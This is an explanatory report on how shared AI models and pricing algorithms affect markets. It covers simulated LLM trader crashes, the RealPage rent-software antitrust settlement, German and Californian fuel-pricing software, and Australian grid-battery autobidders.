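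When all six agents ran on the same model, some models, including several of the strongest, kept the price near 60. Others drove it into bubbles, in which it stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Markets with a mixture of models were unpredictable. The same mixture could settle at 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next, even if most of its agents ran on models that did not form bubbles by themselves. Strong models started following trends when they traded with agents that did. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by doing this, and the price became more volatile.

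So requiring platforms to use a variety of models would not necessarily calm a market. The effect would depend on which models they mixed, and this experiment may exaggerate the danger because the traders' forecasts alone set the price. The kind of AI also mattered in *Ex Machina*, where Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Language models behaved differently from Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

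### How many agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade and then built a market of agents that trade the same way. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares in a company, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole position.

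The simulated share was worth $100 throughout. When the price fell below that, value traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. A fall of at least 5 per cent counted as a flash crash. After a fake headline, the market crashed in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and every run with 300 or more.

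The threshold depends on how fast the shares arrive. Without any AI agents, the market could absorb a seller who disposed of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders would buy at that rate at about $2.50 below the true value, and the price fell 2.6 per cent. Two hundred agents own only 60,000 shares, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes, at about 230 shares a second. They also sell in blocks, and a block of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. The simulation makes trading thinner as prices swing, so the first sales cause later ones to lower the price further per share.

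Some models also deepened price falls that involved no fake news. DeepSeek tended to sell when the price had dropped and its position was losing money. When a large outside sale had already pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent, as in the US flash crash of 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3 per cent. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so 400 Luna agents did not deepen the fall.

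The models also reacted differently to real hoaxes. All three sold every time they read the fake press release that briefly wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's value in 2000. But Luna nearly always held its shares after reading a tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press account in 2013, and it usually explained that the report needed confirmation. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases and often recognised the hoax in its replies. It sold in 96 per cent when the researchers changed the name to "the President". Gemini apparently remembered the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

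Stop-losses, a common safeguard, made the simulated crashes much worse. When each agent had an order that sold automatically after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A rule that barred agents with losses from trading worked far better. So did a rule that blocked agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, which cut the average drop after a fake headline from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 fake-headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with its five-minute average, which was also falling.

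### Why the experiments disagree

Hansen and Lee found that AI agents herd less than people, while Wang and Saxena found that a few hundred of them can crash a market. Both findings can be true because the agents got their information differently. In Hansen and Lee's Federal Reserve experiment, a computer drew a separate signal for each agent, so one false report could not mislead them all. The agents could go wrong together mainly by copying each other or by misreading their signals in the same way. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents did not copy each other, but nearly all of them read the same headline.

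Wang and Saxena's variations on the headline experiment help to show which conditions matter. The table gives the share of runs that crashed with DeepSeek agents, changing one feature at a time:

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original market | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
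| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

(The 93 per cent comes from a smaller set of runs than the 92 per cent above.)

Mixing the models did nothing to prevent the headline crash, because all three sold in response to the headline. Mixing helped more when the error was specific to one model. When the fall started outside the agents, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3 per cent, while a mixture with Luna and Gemini deepened it to 12.8 per cent. This fits the results of Begin and colleagues, whose forecasters made fewer shared errors when they ran on different models. A matchmaker that offers its clients several models can therefore expect some protection from the flaws of each model, but little from a false story that all of them act on.

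Giving agents different personalities, such as a long-term saver and a day trader, helped when there were 200 of them, because some chose to hold. But some personalities were momentum traders, who sell when prices fall, and 400 Luna agents with this mix deepened the outside fall from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent. Varying the pace of decisions worked best against the headline, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97 per cent of runs. Varying the pace has the same benefit as rebalancing on random dates, although clients face some delay.

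The number of agents needed to crash the price depends on how thin the market is. In a market ten times deeper, about 3,000 agents crashed it almost every time. Fifteen hundred agents, enough for a market five times deeper than the original, would be about 1 per cent of Robinhood's AI trading accounts. But they would all have to own stock in the same company, and each agent's 300 shares, at $100 a share, would be worth $30,000, more than many small investors hold in one company. The simulated value traders always know the true price and keep buying, whereas real buyers might step back in a panic, which would make a crash worse. A company might also deny the story within minutes and stop the selling.

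Agents can also build up a common exposure slowly, without a crash or headline. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which most models preferred technology stocks and large companies, and held on to their first judgement as evidence against it grew. In another, models largely copied the analyst's rating in a report, even when it was fake. Clients of such models might own much the same shares even if they never traded on the same day.

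There are a few signs of such effects outside the laboratory. Hansen and Lee cite research that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on it enough to affect trading and market outcomes. Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence that access to generative AI made behaviour in the cryptocurrency market more similar. Neither finding shows how correlated AI agents' trades are, or how that correlation changes in a crisis.

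Agents that trade differently on quiet days may all sell on a bad one. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress. Wang and Saxena's measurements are weak evidence that some models might. When the price had dropped 6 per cent in five minutes and its position was losing money, DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases, with no headline to prompt it.

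## RealPage and rent-setting software

Landlords who use rent-setting software from RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, send it private figures about their buildings every day and get back recommended rents. The landlords are the principals and RealPage is the matchmaker. If rival landlords keep rents high through it, RealPage is also the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

RealPage sells revenue management software, which adjusts prices as supply and demand change. Airlines were the first to use such programs. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) dates the first use by apartment landlords to about 2005. RealPage already owned one of the two leading programs, YieldStar, when it bought the other, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017. The purchase gave it more than 80 per cent of the market. It now also sells AI Revenue Management (AIRM).

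### How the program arrived at a rent

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. The company settled before trial, so no court decided whether the government's account was right. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement and describes how the government believed the software worked.

AIRM and YieldStar took data from landlords' property management software. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies to those offers, and occupancy forecasts. Unlike advertised rents, which are public, these data show what tenants pay after discounts and how many apartments are about to become vacant. Landlords entered data into LRO themselves, sometimes including rivals' private figures.

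RealPage used the data in two ways. It trained three models on them for AIRM, one to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment in a particular building and two to predict whether a tenant whose lease is ending will renew. Then, each time the program ran for a building, it combined such predictions with current figures from that building and its competitors to recommend a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments. Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages more than 240,000 apartments, reviewed these recommendations daily, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the company's settlement.

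Several features of the program allegedly pushed rents up. It calculated a range of market rents from competitors' data and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it. For example, if competitors' rents for a one-bedroom apartment ran from $1,500 to $2,000, the program would recommend $2,050 when strong demand pointed to that rent, but $1,500 when weak demand pointed to $1,450. Many of the competitors used the same program, so its recommendations to one building could help set the floor for the next.

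Another feature raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. The program could also raise rents by lowering the number of leases it aimed to sign. An "auto-accept" setting put recommendations into effect without anyone reviewing them, and the government alleged that RealPage made rejecting one slow and difficult. Landlords also met at RealPage events, where they allegedly discussed pricing strategies. Some landlords, as well as RealPage, spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships.

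RealPage denied wrongdoing and, when it settled, complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about its software, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Two points support its case. First, landlords could turn down any recommendation. Even the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that wants tougher enforcement, accepts this in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). Second, a program that follows demand closely should sometimes cut rents sooner than a human manager would, which benefits tenants.

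### Why a shared program might charge more

Two landlords, A and B, have no costs. If A charges p and B charges q, A lets 10 − p + 0.5q apartments, and B's demand has the same form. A's profit is p(10 − p + 0.5q). As A raises p, its profit changes at the rate 10 − 2p + 0.5q, so A raises its rent until that rate is zero. B does the same. Because the landlords are alike, they charge the same price, so 10 = 1.5p and each charges 6.67, the competitive price.

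Now both landlords use one program, which counts each dollar of the rival's profit as w dollars. When A raises its rent by one unit, half a tenant moves to B and pays q there. The program therefore adds 0.5wq to the benefit of raising A's rent. With equal prices, the condition becomes 10 − 1.5p + 0.5wp = 0, which gives:

p = 10/(1.5 − 0.5w)

| Weight on the rival's profit (w) | Price | Apartments let by each | Profit of each |
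|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

At w = 1 the landlords charge the joint-profit price, but each would earn more by charging less. If B charges 10, A does best at 7.5, earning 56.25 while B earns 37.5. The same problem arises in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, and it is why features that discourage landlords from rejecting recommendations matter so much to the government's case.

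Rents can rise even if landlords do not fully follow the program's recommendations. If only A follows a recommendation of 10, B's best reply is 7.5, which is still 12.5 per cent above the competitive price. If both landlords set their rents halfway between 10 and their best reply to the other's rent, each charges about 8.57. A low acceptance rate would therefore be weak evidence that the software has no effect on rents.

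Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, points out that the software company may also have its own incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level, even if its clients neither support this nor know about it. In the example, each landlord earns about 5.6 more when both raise the rent from 6.67 to 10, and the company could collect some of that in fees. It could do so only while both landlords kept using the software, and either one would earn even more by quitting while the other still charged 10. Harrington (2024) quotes a 2018 paper from the UK's competition authority, which warned that an industry relying on a single algorithm might gain "the ability and incentive to increase prices".

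*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) models programs that adjust prices to rapid changes in demand, and compares programs that have data on changes in a rival's demand with programs that don't. In the model, sharing these data makes each seller's price respond more to its own demand and to its rival's, so prices become more correlated. Both effects are stronger when one outside company designs all the programs.

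In the two-landlord example, suppose demand for A's apartments rises by 1 and demand for B's does not change. If only A's program has this information, A's price rises by 0.50 and B's does not change. If the landlords share the information but each maximises its own profit, A's price rises by 0.53 and B's by 0.13. If a common program maximises their joint profit, A's price rises by 0.67 and B's by 0.33. When the changes in demand at the two buildings are unrelated, the correlation between the two rents is 0 in the first case, 0.47 in the second and 0.8 in the third. This is a clear case of engineered correlation, because the tenants are the same in all three cases.

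In the model of Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, data sharing raises total welfare when each firm designs its own program and lowers it when firms use a common design. Sharing also harms consumers more under a common design. A blanket ban on data sharing would therefore give up some benefits in markets where firms write their own programs.

### Do landlords price for themselves or together?

Calder-Wang and Kim investigated which value of w best describes how real landlords set rents. They hand-collected the dates when management companies adopted the software and combined them with rents and occupancy for individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. They then estimated how tenants choose among buildings, and tested whether adopters' rents fitted own-profit pricing (w = 0) or joint-profit pricing among users of the same software (w = 1).

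This kind of test relies on costs, which the researchers cannot see. Suppose both landlords in the example charge 11 and each lets 4.5 apartments. A landlord that considers only its own profit loses one tenant for each extra dollar it charges alone, so it sets a markup over cost of 4.5, and its cost per apartment must be 6.5. If the two landlords raise rents together, each loses only half a tenant per extra dollar, so their markup is 9 and their cost must be 2.

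Each theory implies different costs, and the researcher asks which costs are more plausible. Suppose a building's competitor adopts the same software and rents in both buildings rise. Own-profit pricing implies that the building's costs jumped just when its competitor adopted the software, which is hard to believe, while joint-profit pricing implies that its costs stayed the same and its markup rose.

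The test favoured joint-profit pricing among landlords who used the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this raised the average markup by $25 per apartment per month across 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.26 billion a year. But their pairwise test only shows which of two theories fits the data better, and both might be wrong. Landlords might, for example, give their rivals' profits some weight, but less than their own. The result also depends on the estimates of how tenants choose, because the same rents imply different markups if buildings are closer substitutes than estimated.

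The main alternative to collusion as an explanation is that the software responds better to demand, and Calder-Wang and Kim find that it does. Adopters had lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* also finds that, during recoveries, rents were higher and occupancy lower in markets where more landlords used the software. A cartel would produce that pattern, but so might a program acting for one landlord, because it can be worth leaving an apartment empty when a better offer may come next month.

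Fixed capacity could also explain why the estimate is small. An article published by PYMNTS argues that a nearly full building has little room for tenants driven away by a rival's higher rent, so the rivals are poor substitutes and gain little by coordinating. If each landlord in the example owns only five apartments, competition alone brings the price to 10, because each would have more than five willing tenants at any lower price, and a cartel would gain nothing. With six apartments each, the competitive price would be 8, while a cartel would charge 10 and leave one apartment empty in each building.

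By this argument, coordination should do the most harm in markets with many empty apartments. But adopters cut rents faster than others in downturns, which counts slightly against the cartel theory. Still, a cartel may also cut prices when demand falls, though by less than competitors would, so the speed of the cuts can't show whether adopters are colluding.

Joint-profit pricing does not have to mean that landlords agreed to anything, either. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, distinguishes an "information effect" from a "collusion effect". It starts from the point that shared information can change prices even when every landlord acts only for itself, as in the second case above, where the correlation reached 0.47. It uses an extension of Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which does not require the researcher to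 know exactly what each landlord knew. Rents that no such equilibrium could produce would point to collusion.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, put the cost of coordination higher, at about $70 a month for each apartment priced by the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. It found that landlords used RealPage's programs for at least 10 per cent of all US rental units and nearly a quarter of multifamily units.

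That estimate rested on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's own work. In its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), the Council of Economic Advisers took two demand elasticities from that version, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings together. It assumed that the elasticity landlords face moves in a straight line from the first to the second as more of them use the software. At a usage rate of 25 per cent, the elasticity is −4.79 + 0.25 × 2.86, or about −4.08. The textbook rule sets price at cost times ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity without its minus sign, so the rent rises from 1.264 to 1.325 times cost. On a rent of $1,500, the difference is about $70.

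So the method estimates what coordination would cost if adopters set rents jointly, but does not test whether they did. The council acknowledged that it held elasticities constant across price levels and ignored how landlords outside the software respond. It also left out any benefit from rents that follow demand more closely. Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 is the better guide because it comes from a test on actual rents, though their data stop in 2019.

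### The settlement with the Justice Department

The government alleged that landlords unlawfully shared sensitive information through RealPage, that they agreed to use its software in a way that aligned their prices, and that RealPage used its store of private data to shut other software companies out of the market. In January 2025 the government added six property management companies as defendants.

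RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Federal law then required a public comment period. The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight submissions and defended the settlement. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the case. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026. Its summary calls the approval "preliminary", but the comment period had already ended, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, wrote a day later that the judge had signed off.

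The main terms, as the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets them out, answer the allegations one by one:

| Alleged practice | Rule in the decree |
|---|---|
| The program used competitors' private data to recommend rents | It may use only the owner's private data and public data, with some exceptions |
| RealPage trained its models on current leases | Private data must be at least 12 months old and come from leases no longer in force |
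| Recommendations could go above the market range but not below it | Landlords must be able to allow equal room in both directions |
| The program lowered its target number of leases | It may only round the target to a whole number |
| The program raised rents in a full building using competitors' data | It may use only the building's own data for this |
| RealPage pushed landlords to accept recommendations | It may not hinder rejections or reward acceptance, and landlords set their own auto-accept limits |
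| Landlords discussed prices at RealPage meetings | RealPage may not host talk of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |

As an exception, if a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, the program may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may keep using market surveys it conducted up to September 2024, but it may not conduct new ones.

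The limits on training apply to geography as well as the age of the data. The three existing AIRM models are not allowed to contain geographic detail finer than a state, so they can't distinguish Dallas from Houston. Any new model trained on private data is not allowed to distinguish places within the country at all. The Justice Department accepted state-level detail because the local markets in its complaint were metropolitan areas, which are usually smaller than states.

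RealPage will pay for a monitor chosen by the government, who will serve for three years with a possible 18-month extension. The monitor can inspect the source code, question employees and ask for documents on how the models are trained. The decree lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. It can also reopen the case within five years if the terms have not fixed the problem.

RealPage paid no damages or fines and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the DOJ. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) notes that the company had already made some of the required changes.

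### Does the decree change much?

The American Antitrust Institute argued that it might not. The program is barred from using private data from any "unaffiliated property" when it recommends rents. The institute's most alarming objection was that RealPage could read that term as covering only buildings outside its client list, and could then keep pooling all its clients' data.

The text almost rules out this reading. It defines the forbidden data as belonging to owners of buildings that receive software recommendations, so a definition limited to other buildings would cover almost nothing. The exception for new buildings would also be pointless, because RealPage would not need permission to borrow data it could already use. And the decree allows a court to enforce a term according to its purpose even if the wording is unclear. The drafting is still poor, because the definition, read literally,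 may miss private data from a landlord who uses RealPage's other products but no pricing software. The institute recalls that the Justice Department went back to court over its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster to clarify terms it had thought clear.

The institute also objects that RealPage can use data a landlord enters about someone else's building, both to train its models and to recommend rents. The decree explicitly forbids using such data for training, but it does allow it for recommendations, because its definition of forbidden data does not cover anything a landlord enters. The Justice Department therefore overstated the decree's limits when it told the court that recommendations would use only public data and an owner's own private data.

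The gap matters most for LRO, which uses figures that landlords enter by hand. A landlord that learns a competitor's occupancy forecast in conversation can enter it, and LRO can use it when recommending that landlord's rents. This loophole is much narrower than the old arrangement. RealPage is not allowed to pass the forecast on to other clients, so the program no longer pools their data. A landlord would have to collect each rival's data itself, and exchanging such data may break antitrust law anyway.

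The institute's best argument is that common pricing rules can raise rents even when no private data change hands. In its hypothetical example, RealPage tells every client in a city to raise rents by 20 per cent. Each client guesses that the others have received the same advice, so it feels safe raising its rent by 10 per cent. The decree does not cap recommended rents or prohibit a program from counting a rival's profit as its client's own.

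In the two-landlord example, the decree removes the rival's private data, so A's price no longer reacts when demand rises at B, and the correlation between their rents falls back to 0. But the average price depends on w, not on the data. A program that set w = 1 without private data on the other landlord would still charge 10 on average instead of 6.67. It would only need a rough idea of how readily tenants move between the two buildings.

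Keeping the price at 10 would be harder than before, though. Little would deter landlords from charging 7.5, since RealPage may no longer reward them for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them. The program could still use competitors' advertised rents, and rivals who watch each other's public prices can sometimes keep them high without any help. But advertised rents leave out private discounts, such as a free month, which are a natural way to undercut a cartel in secret. An intermediary with access only to advertised prices would therefore be much less able to enforce a cartel than one with access to every signed lease.

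The decree requires RealPage to let landlords set the software so that recommendations can fall as far below the market range as they can rise above it, but landlords need not use this setting. Landlords may also use the software to record why someone rejected a recommendation, so a head office that wants its local managers to follow the program can still make them explain each refusal.

The institute also suggests that RealPage would accept limits that make its models worse at spotting a local downturn because public sources, such as Zillow's monthly rent data, will fill the gap. That would mostly help tenants, who can also use public data to compare rents. The program can still detect a sharp drop in applications at its client's own building, so large buildings should lose little. A small building gets too few applications for a reliable forecast, so it may lose some of the quick rent cuts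 that Calder-Wang and Kim found.

### The landlords' settlements

The decree against RealPage also sets the standard for its clients. Greystar, a large property manager, settled separately, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina entered its *Final Judgment* (2026) on 2 March. The judgment is stricter than RealPage's decree on several points. Greystar may not use software whose models were trained on other owners' private data, however old, or software with a price floor based on competitors' private data, and it may not attend RealPage's meetings. But a later paragraph lets Greystar use any product that complies with the RealPage decree, despite the stricter rules on software. Once the court approved that decree in May, Greystar could return to RealPage's software without special certification.

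LivCor, another landlord, reached a similar deal with nine states, set out in the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026). LivCor pays $7 million, which the judgment describes as not a penalty, and admits no wrongdoing. The judgment bars it from feeding other companies' private data into its own pricing program or pooling rents and occupancy across buildings with different owners. LivCor too may use any software that meets the RealPage terms. The judge entered the judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

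These exceptions make some sense, since a common standard is easier to supervise and lets RealPage compete for business. They also mean that any weakness in RealPage's decree carries over to the landlords. For example, a landlord that chooses a product that follows the RealPage terms is subject to the 12-month rule instead of the strict ban on training with competitors' data. Some states have since passed laws that go further than the decree.

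Tenants got money from separate lawsuits, brought from late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. The settlement fund holds $359,925,000 for people who rented directly from a landlord with a RealPage licence between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The defendants who settled deny all the allegations.

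If the overcharge Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, had lasted throughout those seven years, tenants would have overpaid by about $9 billion, and the fund would return about 4 per cent of that. The comparison is crude because the estimate comes from earlier years and a settlement also reflects the chance that the tenants would have lost at trial. Even so, the landlords as a group probably kept most of whatever they gained.

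It is hard for outsiders to check whether rents are now lower than they would otherwise have been. The monitor's reports go to the government, and the decree keeps them confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure. The American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to track rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay too high. But a rise or fall in rents would not by itself show the decree's effect, since rents also depend on wages, interest rates and new construction. Repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's test on buildings whose software changed under the decree would be more informative, because it tests whether landlords still price as though their rivals' profits were their own.

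## Shared pricing software for fuel and grid batteries

Petrol stations post their prices on signs, and Australia's main electricity market publishes every bid, so outsiders can check whether rivals' prices or bids move together when they buy pricing software. Rent software is hard for outsiders to study because landlords keep their leases private.

### When both petrol stations buy the software

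Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. A government office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, makes the stations' prices public. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers this from their prices.

A program can change prices more often than a manager can, in smaller steps, and can react to a rival within minutes. The researchers searched each station's price history for structural breaks, which are dates when these pricing habits change abruptly and stay changed. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. The method can still mislabel a station, for example if a new manager liked to change prices often. Random mistakes like this would make the software's effect look smaller than it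 is. But if a brand overhauled its whole pricing strategy in 2017, the overhaul could have caused both the breaks and higher profits.

Stations may also adopt the software because of a local change, such as a rival closing, that would have raised their margins anyway. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using head offices' decisions to adopt the software, which make a brand's stations more likely to get it regardless of local conditions.

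Adoption raised margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs), but only at stations with competitors nearby. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors put the average rise at 9 per cent. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose 28 per cent when both did. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, that would add about 2.2 cents, or just over a euro on a 50-litre tank. In the 2024 version, margins in markets with three stations likewise rose only if all three adopted.

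The results fit weaker competition better than improved demand prediction, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors and at stations whose rivals had not adopted the software. Margins began to rise only about a year after both rivals had adopted. A program might need that long to learn by trial and error that undercutting a fast-reacting rival is unprofitable. A program designed from the start to count the rival's profit, the mechanism at issue in the RealPage case, would probably have raised margins sooner.

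The study shows what happens when rivals all automate their pricing, which is not quite the same as sharing a supplier. According to Harrington, many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so some neighbouring stations probably did share a supplier. But researchers can't tell from prices whose software a station runs. The study's researchers also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

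### The lawsuit against Kalibrate

On 22 June 2026, three drivers sued the fuel-pricing company Kalibrate and several petrol station chains in a federal court in Sacramento. The chains include Marathon, BP, Speedway, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons, and together they run more than 1,700 stations in California, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). The drivers want to represent everyone who has bought petrol since June 2022 at a Californian station using Kalibrate's software.

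Their lawyer Economides, in *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc* (Kalibrate's legal name), describes a program that connects directly to a station's pumps and signs. Stations can override its prices, but Kalibrate reportedly boasts in its marketing that customers leave up to 90 per cent of pricing decisions to the program.

The complaint alleges that customers send Kalibrate their private sales volumes and costs, which, unlike prices, are not posted on station signs. The program then uses data from nearby stations to estimate how many drivers would go elsewhere if a station charged more. It also has a menu for starting or following a "restoration", a large price rise that nearly all the stations in an area make at about the same time.

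The menu does not prove collusion. Harrington notes that petrol prices often move in cycles, rising sharply and then falling gradually, so a program that follows a restoration may just be doing what managers did before. An option to start a restoration is harder to explain innocently, though a large chain might raise prices on its own in the hope that others would follow. The complaint also quotes Kalibrate's advice that "it's critical to avoid a race to the bottom."

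The evidence on prices is thinner. The complaint cites research suggesting that pricing software raises petrol prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average at current prices, and by up to 30 cents where most stations use it. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports alleged overcharges of up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel. The complaint also reports that prices at one Californian station run by Albertsons rose 3 to 4 cents soon after it adopted the software. Without a comparison with nearby stations that did not adopt it, this is weak evidence that the software caused the rise.

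California's high gasoline prices have other causes as well. The state's refining capacity has fallen by 30 per cent in five years and its rules require a cleaner, more expensive fuel, as S&P Global's *California gasoline lawsuit shifts focus to retailers after refinery crackdown* (2026) points out. State officials still find a gap of 40 to 50 cents a gallon that known costs don't explain, but that gap could come from several parts of the supply chain.

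The German results are also a problem for the plaintiffs. In Germany's small markets, margins rose only when every station adopted pricing software. The chains the plaintiffs sued control 17 of the 52 stations around Victorville, California, and between 26 and 41 per cent of stations in the other areas the complaint lists. The other 35 stations around Victorville could undercut the chains. Some of them may use the software too, since Kalibrate keeps most of its customers' names confidential and advertises that it prices fuel for eight of the ten largest US fuel retailers.

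The defendants have said little in public. Kalibrate and most of the chains did not respond to requests for comment when the suit was filed. BP told S&P Global that it typically does not comment on active litigation. Walmart said it was reviewing the complaint and would "respond appropriately to the court", according to CSP Daily News' *7-Eleven, Circle K and other retailers sued over AI price-fixing scheme*. The case is one of the first under a 2025 California law on shared pricing algorithms. It appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling.

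If the lawsuit goes ahead, company records could show exactly when each chain adopted the software, which the German researchers had to guess. According to the complaint, Albertsons has used it since at least 2009, Marathon since 2020, Speedway since 2021, and Walmart and Circle K since 2025. Because the chains started in different years, an economist could compare prices before and after each one adopted the software.

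### What a battery's software decides

Large batteries on Australia's grid charge around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers in each region until they meet demand, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied 52 batteries in this market from April 2025 to February 2026.

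Most of these batteries use an autobidder, a program that writes their offers. Each day, it picks ten prices at which the battery might sell the next day and ten at which it might charge. For each of the next day's 288 five-minute intervals, it sets how many megawatts to offer at each price, and it can change these quantities ("rebid") until shortly before the interval. The program also splits the battery's capacity between selling energy and earning fees for keeping the grid's frequency steady.

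The owner sets limits, such as how much risk to take, and the program combines these with price forecasts and the battery's current charge. Energy sold at 6 pm is not available at 7 pm, so if the program predicts a shortage at 7, it sets a higher price at 6. Owners can overrule the program, but Eschenbaum thinks they rarely do because the calculation is so complex.

No public register lists which software each battery uses, so Eschenbaum compiled one by hand from software companies' investor filings, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software. He linked 42 of the 52 batteries to 11 providers, though some of the links are only probable and he could not see whether an owner switched provider during the study. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10. Together they controlled about 4.5 of the 6.6 gigawatts with a known provider, or about two thirds.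 The largest provider had about 60 per cent of this capacity in New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, but only 29 per cent in South Australia.

### Changing bids at the same moment

Eschenbaum measured how closely the bids of each pair of batteries moved together within each day. He compared the months before and after 1 July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. The table gives the average correlations for offers to sell energy. The "level" of a bid is where the battery places its capacity among the ten prices.

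| Pair of batteries | Timing of rebids, before | Timing of rebids, after | Level of bids, before | Level of bids, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.178 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.271 | 0.226 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.180 |

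When a battery rebids depends mainly on its software provider. Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids at the same moments, even in regions with different local conditions, perhaps because the software updates bids on a common schedule. Neighbouring batteries with different software rarely changed theirs at the same time.

Bid levels follow a different pattern. All batteries bid somewhat alike because they face the same daily solar cycle, and across regions, sharing a software provider made almost no difference to the correlation after the reform (0.178 against 0.180). Within a region it made a large difference, with a correlation of 0.371 for neighbours on the same software and 0.226 for other neighbours. By the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers, ten batteries correlated at 0.371 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and ten correlated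 at 0.226 to about 3.3.

Eschenbaum concludes that batteries with the same provider moved together more after the reform. This is clearly true of timing, but the correlation between the bid levels of neighbours with the same provider did not change. The correlation fell for every other kind of pair, so these neighbours became more alike only relative to other pairs. The reform also had a benefit, as the share of sampled intervals in which batteries could have earned at least $1 more by rearranging their energy offers fell from 21.7 to 8.8 per cent.

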